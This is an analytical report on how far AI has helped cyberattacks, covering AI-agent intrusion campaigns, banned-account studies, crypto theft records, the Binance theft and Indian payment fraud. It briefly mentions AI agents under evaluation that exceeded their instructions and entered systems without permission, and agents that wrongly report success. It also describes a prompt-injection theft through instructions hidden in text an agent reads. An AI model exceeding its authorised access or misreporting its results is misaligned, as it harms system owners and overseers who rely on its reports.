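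News headlines focused on the 11 minutes between when the agents first examined the program's interface and when they wrote files to the server. *SecBlog Weekly 013* (Reed, 2026) points out that the agents gained full control only in a later session, contrary to one headline. The 11 minutes also exclude nearly a day of failure. But persistence is useful to an attacker, and a person might well have stopped after the first 10,000 passwords. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the flaw was serious enough for the US government to add it to the list of flaws that agencies must patch.

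The agents could break into systems on their own, but the human operator stepped in for one session to give them a route into a second university's network and direct them to other machines there. Amazon linked the operator to China but not to any particular organisation, so it isn't clear whether this was a lone attacker.

CSIS had also argued that AI was not producing zero-day exploits at scale. The university attack is one counterexample, and CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it* describes another, a zero-day that a well-known crime group had planned to use on many victims. Two cases don't amount to scale, but they show that attackers have begun to use an ability that models had previously shown mainly in tests.

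An AI-run campaign against the print-management software PaperCut also provides evidence of autonomy beyond Cairn. GreyNoise recorded unauthorised access to more than 223 systems by the end of September 1. The attackers' system adjusted its own pace and automatically found and fixed a bug during the campaign.

Investigators can't assume from the use of the AI platform Cairn alone that a break-in was the work of a lone criminal or of a state. Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, counts at least three separate attackers using Cairn for lasting access and financial theft. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) reports its use in attacks that look more like spying.

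### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

Dramatic campaigns may be unusual among people who misuse AI. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques.

The most common use was malware development, which 560 accounts (67%) asked for help with. Only 54 (6.5%) used AI for *lateral movement*, which is moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. That fits the earlier finding that AI systems were better at writing code than at moving through networks. But attackers have to get into a network before they need help moving around it, and many of these people may never have got in.

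The researchers also gave each account a risk score, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. The scores measure how worrying the activity was rather than whether the attacks worked, so someone who made alarming requests but broke into nothing could still score highly.

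Accounts that used AI for lateral movement scored about ten points higher than the rest on a 100-point scale. The researchers treat this as a sign that the most dangerous users have moved from preparing attacks to carrying them out. That seems reasonable, but the scoring gives extra weight to techniques such as lateral movement, which probably explains some of the gap.

One attacker can open several accounts and a team can share one, so the number of accounts may differ from the number of attackers. The study also covers only accounts that Anthropic caught and knew enough about to classify, which leaves out people who avoided detection, used other companies' models or downloaded their own. The study period ended before the Cairn campaigns began, so the 6.5% figure may already be too low.

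### Who gets caught, and who reports it

Researchers could observe all three campaigns because someone, or someone's agent, had left a server or panel open, and the university attack came to light the same way. Gambit's September report also relied on an attacker's server that the firm had recovered. Attackers who lock their control panels are largely missing from this evidence. Snorre found no obvious state activity on the open panels, but assumed that state hackers would know how to secure them.

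This could make lone attackers look less capable than they are, if the more careful ones are also more skilled. But it probably makes them look more dependent on autonomous agents than they are. An agent keeps a detailed log of its work, while someone who asks a chatbot for advice and then types the commands may leave no sign of AI on the victim's machines. Unit 42 notes that the Hermes agent created evidence that manual hacking would not have left.

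The companies that publish these cases also have something to gain. Palo Alto Networks sells security products and lists several of them in its report on the Hermes campaign. It calls the failed session a "functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability" and says the agent did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes. That estimate seems high, since the analysis included checking the versions of about 40 servers, which a simple script could do. Anthropic has an interest in showing that it catches people who misuse its models.

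These interests are a reason to separate the facts from the framing, and some of the facts are fairly well established. Unit 42 reported that the agent compromised nothing, even though success would have made a better story. Reuters independently checked the Cairn activity and got replies from several victims. But much of the total of more than 100 companies seems to depend on the agents' own records, and agents can wrongly report success. AWS concluded that the FortiGate attacker had relied on basic security failures, which owners can fix with stronger passwords and two-factor authentication.

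CSIS cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89% from 2024 to 2025. That number would go up if existing hackers started using AI without attacking any more often than before.

### The same person without AI

Uplift can't be measured directly from any of these cases, because nobody knows what the same operator would have done without AI. If the FortiGate attacker could have broken into 500 firewalls with an ordinary password-guessing script, the uplift would be 100 firewalls, plus whatever the AI-written tools achieved inside the networks. AWS thinks the operation would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team. That expert judgement, based on the tools and the attacker's mistakes, may well be right, but it doesn't come from comparing the attack with a similar one done without AI.

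It is also unclear which attackers gain the most from AI. Cisco Talos found that some attackers used it to build tools with limited functions and then struggled to improve them, while sophisticated attackers built highly effective systems. CSIS expected the biggest gains to go to mid-level attackers, who know enough to spot a model's mistakes but lack the staff to work at scale. Guru and colleagues, by contrast, found only a weak correlation (0.28) between an attacker's technical skill and the rest of their risk score, with skill accounting for about 8% of the variation.

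These findings can all be true. The risk score partly reflects what people asked a model to do, and a novice can ask for a plan to take over a company's network as easily as an expert can. An expert's advantage appears when the plan fails. The FortiGate attacker received technically accurate instructions but got stuck whenever a network didn't match them. Agents like Cairn's could reduce a novice's disadvantage, because they read the error and try something else without asking their operator. If so, skill will matter less for the break-in than it did in the winter, and novices could gain more than Talos and CSIS expected.

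The most direct test would be to give people of different skill levels the same practice network, and give AI to half the people at each level. The closest comparison in these cases is the Hermes server, where the same person worked both by hand and through an agent and did better by hand. But the operator and the agent attacked different software, and Unit 42 found signs that the operator had used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the folders where they developed exploits. No chat logs survived on the server, so AI may have helped with some of the "manual" successes too.

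## What crypto loss records show

Case reports mostly cover attackers who left a server or control panel open, whereas a theft from a blockchain is visible however careful the thief was. Loss records can therefore help test a claim that spread in the spring of 2026, that AI has made contract code the main point of attack. Cointelegraph reported that in May, after thieves had taken about $630 million from crypto services in one month, OpenZeppelin founder Manuel Aráoz declared "all of DeFi unsafe". If the claim about contract code is right, contract flaws should account for a growing share of the stolen money.

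### The totals with and without Binance

DefiLlama, a public database of DeFi services and crypto thefts, lists 377 incidents worth $8.84 billion from January to November 2026. In the same months of 2025 it lists 134 incidents worth $2.69 billion. Most of the 2026 money went in a single theft from the exchange Binance in October, which Moon (2026), in *Binance attackers used fake job interviews*, puts at $6.34 billion. Without it, losses come to

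$8.84 billion − $6.34 billion = $2.50 billion

which is 7% less than in 2025, although the number of incidents nearly tripled.

That comparison makes 2026 look better than it should, because the 2025 total still includes a record theft. In February 2025, hackers took $1.46 billion from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. According to the FBI's account in Fortune (2026), they got in through the laptop of a software developer at another company whose platform Bybit used. If the largest theft in each year is left out, losses doubled from 2025 to 2026.

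| January to November | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 134 | 377 | 2.8 times |
| Total loss | $2.69 billion | $8.84 billion | 3.3 times |
| Total without Binance | $2.69 billion | $2.50 billion | −7% |
| Total without each year's largest theft | $1.23 billion | $2.50 billion | 2.0 times |
| Average loss without each year's largest theft | $9.2 million | $6.6 million | −28% |
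| Median loss | About $811,000 | About $400,000 | −51% |

The comparison in CertiK (2026) also depends on whether the Bybit hack is counted. Losses in the first half of 2026 were 47% lower than in the first half of 2025 with Bybit included in the 2025 total, and about 28% higher without it.

A single theft can also reverse a conclusion about the whole year. In July, Haseeb Qureshi of the crypto investment firm Dragonfly called fears of a "hackpocalypse" a false alarm, partly because thieves were taking less money per month than before. By the end of November, the monthly average was about $804 million, up from $245 million a year earlier. Both the July and November figures depend on a few very large thefts, so they are of little use for judging how much AI has helped lone attackers. TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) counted 201 hacks in the first half of 2026, and eight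 of them, about 4%, accounted for roughly 75% of the money stolen.

### Flawed code and stolen keys

Contract flaws made up about half of the incidents DefiLlama recorded for 2026 but only about 5% of the losses, or roughly $440 million. Compromised keys and systems cost about $7.3 billion. The gap is narrower without Binance, with contract flaws accounting for about 18% of losses and compromised keys and systems for about 38%.

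Other firms reported similar results before the Binance theft. CertiK attributed 204 of 344 incidents in the first half of the year to flawed code, but only 12% of the losses. Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) attributed 44 of 67 incidents in the second quarter to contract bugs, which cost $87.7 million, or about 11% of total losses. In the same quarter a year earlier, contract bugs had cost $263.1 million, or about 26%. Their share of losses fell during a year in which AI models got much better at attacking code.

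Most of the April losses that alarmed Aráoz were of a different kind. Two thefts that Hacken attributes to North Korea, from the trading service Drift and from KelpDAO, accounted for $577 million. At Drift, the hackers spent about six months winning over people who could approve transactions, and obtained signed approvals that they could submit later. They emptied the vaults in about twelve minutes. KelpDAO relied on a single outside system to confirm that tokens arriving from other blockchains were genuine. The hackers compromised that system, obtained about 116,500 unbacked tokens, and borrowed real money against them.

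Hacken says an ordinary code audit would not have caught either problem, which supports its decision to count both as failures of keys and infrastructure. But an analyst could reasonably call KelpDAO's dependence on one checker a design flaw. Moving that case into the contract category would raise the category's share of the quarter's losses from 11% to about 50%. Some smaller cases are also hard to classify. Hacken lists the theft from TrustedVolumes under access control, though the thief exploited a missing check in the service's own code.

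Measured by value, the claim about contract code is wrong in all of these tallies. It has more support when measured by number of incidents, because TRM Labs attributes much of the increase in hacks to code exploits. The number of incidents is also a better guide to lone attackers' activity, since they are more likely to be behind many small thefts than a six-month operation against a trading service.

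### More thefts, and smaller ones

The median loss in DefiLlama's records halved, which is consistent with the break-even model's prediction for when cheaper scans make small contracts worth attacking. But the median would also fall if defenders stopped thefts sooner, the stolen coins were worth less, or trackers got better at detecting small thefts.

Both large and small thefts increased from 2025 to 2026, but small ones grew faster. The median loss in 2026 was $400,000, so about 189 of that year's 377 incidents were at least that large. DefiLlama lists only 134 incidents of any size for 2025, so thefts of $400,000 or more rose by at least 40%. Thefts below $400,000 rose from at most 67 to about 188, at least a 2.8-fold increase.

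Lower prices can't explain the increase in the number of thefts, and they could explain the whole fall in the median only if the typical stolen asset had lost about half its value. Valuing every theft at the same set of prices would show how much price changes matter. If prices did fall, the amount stolen, measured in coins, grew even more than these figures show.

Faster containment is a weak explanation for lower losses from contract exploits, because many of them finish within one transaction. Containment generally lowers the recorded loss only when it interrupts the theft, since headline figures usually include money that defenders freeze afterwards. CertiK recorded $115 million frozen or returned in the first half of the year, about 9% of the gross total, and reports it separately.

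Better counting is harder to rule out as an explanation for the rise in recorded exploits. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) compares several trackers for the first half of the year. The security firm Blockaid found more exploits in those six months than in all of 2025, with losses of over $1 billion. The bug-bounty platform Immunefi counted 207 incidents and $972 million in losses, while QuillAudits, which covered only DeFi, counted 87 and $935 million. If CertiK's 344 incidents and $1.32 billion are included, the highest count is about four times the lowest, but the highest loss is only about 1.4 times the lowest. The trackers agree on the big thefts because these are widely known. The total for small thefts depends on who is counting and what they include. Beosin's *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* (2026), for example, leaves out minor phishing and insider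 thefts that companies never disclosed.

CertiK counted 345 incidents in the first half of 2025 and 344 in the first half of 2026. The flat total is serious evidence against a hacking boom, but it combines a fall in phishing with a rise in other incidents. Phishing cases, in which thieves trick people into giving up access or approving a transfer, fell from 132 to 63, while all other incidents rose 32%, from 213 to 281. TRM Labs, by contrast, found that hacks rose from 83 to 201, a factor of 2.4.

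CertiK may show less growth because it was already recording many small thefts in 2025, which would leave it fewer to add as its methods improved. CertiK's *2025 Skynet Hack3D Web3安全报告* (2025) gives a median loss of $103,996 for that year, about an eighth of DefiLlama's. CertiK's median then rose to $138,703 in the first half of 2026 while DefiLlama's fell, although the drop in phishing cases may have affected CertiK's figure. Better counting therefore probably explains some of the near-tripling in DefiLlama's list. The actual number of thefts could have risen by much less than 2.8 times, but it probably did rise, because CertiK's non-phishing cases also increased.

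### How the Binance theft worked

Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, holds coins for its customers. In November it published an initial report on the theft, which The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) describes in detail.

In June, an employee on Binance's wallet development team downloaded a tool that hackers had tampered with. A person familiar with the attack said the hackers had advertised the fake version so that it appeared above the real one in search results. Binance later noticed, replaced the computer and changed the employee's credentials. By then, the hackers had learned what this employee and others on the team did.

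In September, a second engineer was looking for a new job. The hackers arranged interviews with an invented company, including a video meeting with its supposed chief executive. The engineer then downloaded code containing malicious software. On October 20, the hackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems.

Nine days later, they began the theft, using the second developer's computer and the first developer's stolen credentials. They moved 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, out of five internet-connected wallets in four minutes, and then took bitcoin and other coins. Binance suspended withdrawals, but some transfers still went through because the hackers had used 50 signing transactions to change the account's permissions. During the attack, staff had to invent procedures for revoking those permissions. The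 last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first, and the hackers had taken more than $26 million a minute on average.

Binance said about $2.85 billion in assets had been frozen, which would leave a net loss of about $3.5 billion. *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) gives figures of about $2.5 billion frozen and a net loss of roughly $3.8 billion. It says the assets were frozen mostly through quick action by the crypto companies Tether, Circle and Coinbase. Binance said it was repaying its customers.

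Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that the FBI blamed North Korea two days after the theft and linked the attack to a campaign it calls TraderTraitor. Kathryn Westmore of the trade body UK Finance also believed North Korea was responsible. North Korea denies it. The method fits earlier cases. The FBI had also blamed North Korea for the Bybit theft, and Michael Barnhart of the security firm DTEX said experts had warned about fake interviews for years.

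The theft is strong evidence about custody, because the hackers controlled computers that could authorise transfers and didn't need a flaw in a smart contract. Replacing one infected laptop in June wasn't enough, since the hackers could approach somebody else. Binance said it had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026, so a success rate of under 2% was enough for the largest crypto theft on record.

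A state ran the operation, so it is poor evidence about lone attackers. It lasted about five months, and at least one person, or a convincing imitation of one, posed as a chief executive.

AI could let one person carry out parts of such an operation. TRM Labs found a seller offering a year of face-swapping and voice-cloning tools for about $3,000, well within the $10,000 budget of an OC2 operation on RAND's scale. A person with those tools might deceive an employee at a small crypto firm, but the Binance theft doesn't show that anyone working alone has done so.

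It is unclear whether the hackers used AI in the theft. The only AI tool mentioned in Binance's description of the theft was Binance's own. Roberts found no evidence that AI agents carried out the attack, but thought its speed and the spread of the money across thousands of wallets suggested that the hackers had used AI to improve their methods. They may have, but ordinary scripts can also move money quickly, and Binance describes a malicious script.

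Attackers have exploited other companies' own AI systems as well as Binance's. Hacken reports a theft of about $174,000 by *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. Blockaid reports a figure of $216,000 for an attack on a service called Bankr, which may be the same case. Such thefts count as "AI-related" even though the thief may not have used AI.

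### Contracts without published source code

The best argument that AI has influenced contract thefts involves code that people couldn't easily read before. Developers usually publish a contract's source code so that others can check it. If they don't, the contract is *unverified*, and outsiders see only the compiled instructions that the blockchain runs. A *decompiler* can turn those instructions back into something resembling source code, though without most of the names and comments that make code easy to follow. Language models are good at reading decompiled code.

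The analysis firm Chainalysis reported in June that attackers had taken at least $36.7 million over six months in four exploits of unverified contracts, whose source code isn't public. Truebit lost $26.2 million, and Crowdfund Insider lists losses of $5.9 million for Trusted Volumes, $3.2 million for Aperture and $1.4 million for Ekubo. These cases show that hiding the source doesn't protect a contract, but they can't establish a trend because there are only four and Truebit accounts for 71% of the total.

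MEXC's *Unverified Smart Contracts Increasingly Targeted In $36.7M Wave Of Crypto Exploits* (2026) explains the Truebit flaw. The contract calculated the price at which it sold tokens. It was written in an old version of its programming language, in which a number that grew too large wrapped round to a small one, like an odometer passing its highest reading. The attacker could therefore create a huge number of tokens for almost nothing and sell them back for ether. This type of mistake is well known, and a model or a good human auditor would probably recognise it in decompiled code.

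Chainalysis compared the $36.7 million with more than $1 billion stolen from services with verified contracts. The problem looks small beside that larger figure, which can't consist mainly of code exploits because CertiK puts all losses from flawed code in the first half of 2026 at $151.6 million. The four thefts would be about 24% of CertiK's total, if CertiK counted them all and the slightly different dates don't matter much. Neither comparison measures the risk to an unverified contract, which depends on how many exist and how much they hold.

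Sully Hanif of Chainalysis told Cointelegraph that attackers are using language models to analyse compiled contracts at scale. The thefts are consistent with this, but a patient attacker with a decompiler and no AI could also have carried them out. Outsiders check unverified contracts less, and some bug-bounty programmes exclude them, so flaws can go unnoticed for years.

### Why AI's share is unknown

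A blockchain records the transaction that took the money and the address that received it, but not how the thief found the flaw. The record looks the same whether an expert spent a month on the exploit or an AI agent wrote it in an hour.

AI use is easier to notice in scams than in contract exploits, because scam victims often see or hear what the AI produced, while exploit victims usually see only that the pool is empty. TRM Labs found that the share of scam reports in which AI played a part had risen about thirteenfold since 2022. Chainalysis found that scams using AI took $3.2 million per operation, compared with $719,000 for others, though this may be because larger operations are more likely to pay for AI tools.

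Hacken found no contract exploit in the second quarter that investigators had forensically tied to AI, and called the link between model releases and the number of incidents speculation. Zero confirmed cases would mean a lot if AI use were easy to detect. Suppose instead that AI helped with all 44 contract exploits that quarter, and that investigators could prove it in only 1% of such cases. The chance of their proving none would be

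0.99⁴⁴ ≈ 0.64

so a zero would be the most likely result even though every thief had used AI. If they could prove it in 10% of cases, the chance would be only about 1%. Nobody has measured the real detection rate, but CertiK's Natalie Newson has said that proof is difficult, which suggests that it is low.

Other sources make the opposite mistake and treat AI's role as established. OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) links AI to the Drift and KelpDAO thefts, and OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Cause Massive Losses in DeFi Sector* (2026) calls AI's involvement in DeFi losses "clear". Both are AI-written entries in an incident monitor, based on press articles, and the monitor carries a warning not to treat its contents as the OECD's official views. A count of such entries would partly measure how often journalists mention AI.

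TRM Labs says nobody has shown that AI wrote the exploit code used in the largest thefts, but that AI-assisted searches helped drive the record number of hacks. Its index of criminal AI adoption rose from about 28 out of 100 in 2024 to 54 in 2026. The score relies on expert judgement for crimes where TRM Labs can't measure AI use directly, so a score of 54 doesn't mean that AI was involved in 54% of thefts.

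Loss records also omit attacks that work technically but earn nothing. TRM Labs describes JadePuffer, a ransomware attack disclosed in July 2026, in which an AI agent broke in, moved through the network and encrypted files without a person directing the technical work. The victim had no reliable way to pay. A database of stolen funds would not include such an attack, even though it is better evidence of what AI can do than most of the thefts the database records.

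Model providers hold some of the missing data. Every contract has a unique address, so a provider could search its logs for the addresses of robbed contracts and check whether anybody had asked a model to attack them before the theft. Defenders scan the same contracts, so a match would be much stronger evidence if the model had also written an exploit resembling the one recorded on the blockchain. The search would miss attackers who run open-weight models themselves. Police could fill part of that gap by recording which tools a thief used, and for what, whenever they seize the thief's computer.

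Researchers could also test for AI's influence without seeing any attacker's tools. They could list every contract holding more than, say, $10,000 on a given date, have older and newer agents search each one for flaws, and then follow all the contracts for a year. If AI is driving thefts, then soon after a new model's release, attacks should rise on contracts whose flaws only the newer agents can find, and rise much less on contracts whose flaws no agent finds. As in the simulations, the agents' training data would have to end before the thefts.

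Such a study would also count the contracts that weren't robbed, which no loss record includes. Dividing thefts by the total number of contracts of the same age and value would show, for example, whether each old contract had become more likely to be robbed or there were just more old contracts.

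## Official assessments of banks, payment networks and infrastructure

Blockchain thefts are publicly visible, but a bank that loses money may tell only its regulator and the police. Much of the evidence about banks and payment networks therefore comes from official warnings, which often mix actual incidents with ones that officials fear.

### Payments that passed the usual checks

In mid-November 2026, India's CERT-In warned about attackers abusing business workflows. The Hacker News explains that the attackers changed a company's business records or approval relationships, and the company's own payment process then sent the money. They mostly did not tamper with the payment software.

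An attacker who gets into a company's records could replace a supplier's bank account number with their own. The supplier's next invoice would be genuine and the amount correct, so a manager who checked the payment against the altered record could approve it and send the money to the attacker. IANS's *CERT-In warns of AI-driven cyberattacks targeting payment systems across sectors* (2026) quotes CERT-In's warning that a payment may pass "even when the records used to initiate it have been changed without authorisation".

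Human approval therefore protects a payment only if someone also checks changes to the records behind it. CERT-In found gaps in those checks. The victims included financial firms, technology companies that support government-linked payments, and platforms that pay vendors or partners. CERT-In did not say how much money they lost or who took it.

The evidence of AI use in these incidents is weaker than the headlines suggest. A human intruder could also have changed the payment records, and CERT-In's detailed findings about AI agents came from separate threat-hunting (searching networks for signs of intruders). Those findings covered businesses, government bodies and universities. CERT-In found groups of agents that surveyed systems and looked for extra access rights in parallel, rewrote their scripts after errors, and studied software patches to build exploits for known flaws.

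CERT-In also disclosed that AI agents under research and evaluation had gone beyond their instructions and entered systems without permission, so an intrusion confirmed as an AI agent's work doesn't always have a criminal behind it.

### The Crafty Falcon thefts

CERT-In linked AI more directly to a campaign it calls Crafty Falcon. On October 9, it warned that hackers were stealing banks' credentials for application programming interfaces (APIs), the software links lenders use to send payment instructions to banks. At that stage, it said only that the hackers were "possibly" using AI-assisted tools, according to VCCircle's *RBI tightens cyber checks on lenders after spate of hacks* (2026).

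By November 4, CERT-In had named four tools, which Business Standard's *China-linked tools used in AI-driven cyberattacks on Indian financial firms* (2026) lists as ARTEX, PentAGI, Cairn and CyberStrikeAI. The article says the group had breached non-bank lenders, financial technology firms and crypto exchanges. IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) adds that such tools wrote custom attack scripts, adapted malware to a system's responses and carried out large parts of the attack with little human help. CERT-In said agents had cut the time between first access and final impact from days to a few hours.

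The move from "possibly" to four named tools suggests that investigators had found traces of them in the meantime. Outsiders still have less evidence than in the Cairn campaign described earlier, where researchers could look at the attacker's own control panels. Ranjan (2026) reports in *MHA's I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks and machine-speed fraud* that I4C, India's cybercrime centre, warned that criminals were using AI agents to erase their tracks as well as to take funds, which is one reason why evidence may be thin.

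Other features of the campaign don't require AI. The attackers tested a compromised system with small payments before trying large ones. They preferred weekends and holidays, and they returned to firms that had only partly fixed their weaknesses.

The known losses are modest. Two Mumbai lenders lost about $2 million on October 8 and 9 in more than 700 instant transfers from their accounts at ICICI Bank, according to a police complaint that Reuters reviewed. On Sunday, November 1, the microfinance company Spandana Sphoorty lost 78 million rupees, a little under $1 million. IANS's *Spandana Sphoorty reports Rs 7.8 crore cyber fraud* (2026) says the money went to 82 accounts. The loss was about 0.15% of the group's assets under management but 43% of its latest quarterly profit.

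Mathrubhumi (2026), a Malayalam-language newspaper, reported in a headline that small Indian lenders had lost more than 3 billion rupees (roughly $30 million), about ten times the two losses above combined. CERT-In gave no total and did not say which incidents Crafty Falcon carried out. Spandana called its loss a cyber fraud and was still investigating.

These thefts may not show what a lone attacker can now do. CERT-In did not say who was behind Crafty Falcon or where it operated, so it could be one person, but the receiving accounts suggest a group. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In, I4C warn financial firms of AI-driven cyberattacks, unauthorised fund transfers* (2026) says the thieves used *mule accounts*, which receive stolen money on a thief's behalf, and quickly moved or withdrew the money. Somebody had to have 82 of these accounts ready for the Spandana theft. A lone attacker could perhaps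 buy access to them from a criminal supplier, but would then depend on an organisation and have to share the proceeds.

Getting money out still looks like the hardest step for someone working alone. But the Indian cases weaken the idea that keeping a bank's code private protects its money, because the attackers could use stolen credentials or false records to make legitimate systems pay them.

### What supervisors base their warnings on

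India's CERT-In issued a "high-severity" advisory about the capabilities of new AI models on April 26, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns*. Dhanam Online's *AI cyber threat alert* reports that CERT-In believes these models would let even low-skilled people mount complex operations. The next day, the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, sent an advisory to all commercial banks, according to KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI accelerated cyber threats and related safeguards* (2026). In May, CERT-In published a 38-page guide to defences, *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026).

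The lenders robbed in October had plenty of advice. A consultant to large banks told Reuters that banks were slow to put the central bank's directives into practice. Another source said hackers saw smaller lenders and their suppliers as "softer targets". The thefts support CERT-In's prediction of automated attacks, but they don't confirm its prediction about low-skilled attackers, because nobody has said how skilled the thieves were.

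International bodies have mostly written about risks to the whole financial system. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), that new kinds of attack are less of a danger than AI finding and exploiting weaknesses in widely used technology faster and at many institutions at once.

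Some of their evidence comes from real intrusions. They cite CrowdStrike's finding that attackers in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first compromised machine to others, less than the year before. Most of the attacks CrowdStrike detected used no malware and went through authorised routes, much as the Indian attackers did. But these figures cover many kinds of attacker and don't show how much of the extra speed came from AI.

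The IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, went further in June, saying that advanced AI models like Mythos "can be used to destroy the financial system" in the wrong hands, according to The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*. The note's evidence doesn't show how likely this is.

In July, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, published *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin that focuses on costs. It concludes that frontier models help both attackers and defenders but may favour attackers. ABA Banking Journal's *BIS* (2026) reports the bulletin's estimate that launching an attack costs between $50 and $10,000, depending on the model. Even $10,000 is within the budget of an OC2 operation on RAND's scale.

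The bulletin argues that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender must protect everything. That is true of the first break-in, but a thief also has to get through every later step. Easy entry therefore helps a thief much less against a bank with strong checks on payments than against one that relies on keeping people out.

The bulletin also relies on benchmark scores, a sharp rise in security fixes and a growing number of critical flaws, according to GRC Report's *BIS Warns Frontier AI Is Giving Cyber Attackers a Cheaper Way In*. The last two are hard to interpret because defenders who use AI to find and repair more flaws would raise both numbers even if attacks stayed the same.

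Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities. In a letter to G20 ministers dated August 28, he called cyber risk the most immediate concern about frontier AI (FSB, 2026). He wrote that the technology "may have the ability" to change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk, and could undermine confidence across markets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*.

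British and American authorities have similar concerns. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority co-chair a consortium that studies dependence on a few outside suppliers and the faster spread of market shocks, according to Adrian and colleagues. The Federal Reserve's 2025 report on cybersecurity listed AI-enabled fraud, deepfakes and risks from outside suppliers among the main emerging challenges.

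| Assessment | What it rests on | What it warns could follow |
|---|---|---|
| CERT-In, April | Abilities of new models | Complex attacks by low-skilled people |
| CERT-In, November | Unauthorised payments, and AI tools in use against Indian organisations | More attacks on firms with incomplete fixes or weak checks |
| Adrian and colleagues, June | Faster intrusions, model tests and past payment outages | One weakness disrupting many institutions |
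| Aldasoro and colleagues, July | Benchmarks, security fixes and counts of critical flaws | Attackers gaining more than defenders |
| FSB, August | Abilities of frontier models, and firms' reliance on a few suppliers | Loss of confidence across markets |

Only the November warnings are based mainly on thefts, and those thefts were small. The warnings about the whole financial system are based on what AI models can do and how closely financial firms depend on one another. That is a sensible basis for preparing for a crisis, but it gives little idea of how likely one is.

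### How one intrusion could spread

Financial firms share cloud services, operating systems and payment software. A flaw in any of these exposes every firm that uses it, and a failure at a common supplier can stop them all at the same time.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 20 banks each have a 1% chance of a serious outage on a given day. If their outages are independent, the chance that five or more fail together is about one in 730,000. If the outages instead happen only when a supplier shared by all 20 banks fails, and that supplier has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all 20 fail together is one in 100. Each bank's own risk is still 1%, so a supervisor who inspects banks one at a time could miss the problem. Real banks fall somewhere between these two cases.

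Shared suppliers could also let a lone attacker disrupt 20 banks with one break-in instead of 20. A supplier will probably be better protected than a small lender, but CERT-In's warning shows that attackers are already reaching companies that process payments for others.

Payment deadlines can spread the effects of an attack to banks that weren't attacked. Suppose Bank A owes Bank B $500 million by the end of the day, and Bank B plans to use that money to pay Bank C. If an attack stops Bank A's systems at two o'clock, Bank B is still owed the money but can't use it to pay Bank C, so it has to borrow or sell assets quickly. If many banks sell the same bonds at once, the price falls, and the holdings of every other bank that owns those bonds lose value too.

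Loss of confidence can make this worse. Customers who can't reach their money may not know whether the bank has a technical fault or is running out of cash, and if enough of them withdraw what they can, even a healthy bank may run short of cash. An attacker who only wanted disruption could encourage the panic without mule accounts. Adrian and colleagues warn that false stories could increase volatility in markets already under stress.

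The early stages have occurred without an attack. The IMF note cites a failure of the euro area's main payment services in February 2025 and one at the Bank of England in 2023, both of which disrupted core markets. Both had technical causes, and neither led to a banking crisis. They show that a payment system can stop and that the effects reach other firms. An attacker might do more damage than a technical fault by choosing the worst moment or striking again during the repair, but this remains hypothetical.

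In June, the FSB said that patching was important but might add to the problems if firms rushed it or did it badly, according to MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models* (2026). A bank therefore can't simply install every fix the day it appears, even though AI has shortened the time an attacker needs to exploit the flaw that a published fix addresses.

### What slows a theft from a bank

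The amount a thief can take before somebody stops the payments is roughly

loss = amount taken per hour × hours until someone stops it

Limits on the size and number of transfers reduce how fast thieves can take money. The Mumbai thefts averaged about $42,000 an hour over two days, while the Binance thieves took more than $26 million a minute. Part of the difference is that Binance held far more money than the two small lenders in Mumbai, but each of the 700 small transfers there also gave a lender a chance to notice something wrong.

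*Reconciliation* reduces the second quantity. A lender compares the payments that left its account with the loans it meant to pay out, and looks into any that don't match. At the average rate of the Mumbai thefts, a lender that did this every hour and acted at once would have lost tens of thousands of dollars instead of about $2 million. But a lender that checked its payments against a false record would find nothing wrong, so it needs a second record that the attacker can't change.

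Reversing transfers can recover stolen money. Spandana stopped the affected services, asked its bank to reverse the transfers and freeze the receiving accounts, and turned to its insurer. Whether reversals and freezes work depends on how fast the thieves move the money. Instant payments help thieves because they leave the bank almost no time to intervene, and cash withdrawn from a mule account can't be recovered.

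Human approval takes time, so banks can't use it for everything. Nobody could read every instant payment in a country like India. Reviewing changes is more practical, since a company pays a supplier far more often than the supplier's account number changes. A phone call to the supplier, using a number from an older record, would take a few minutes and defeat the attack in the earlier example.

AI puts pressure on these defences mainly by making attacks faster. When an intruder took days to get from the first machine to the payment system, a security team had days to notice. If the time falls to a few hours, an attack that starts on Saturday night may be over before anyone comes to work. But a faster agent still can't make a bank send more than its limits allow unless it can change those limits.

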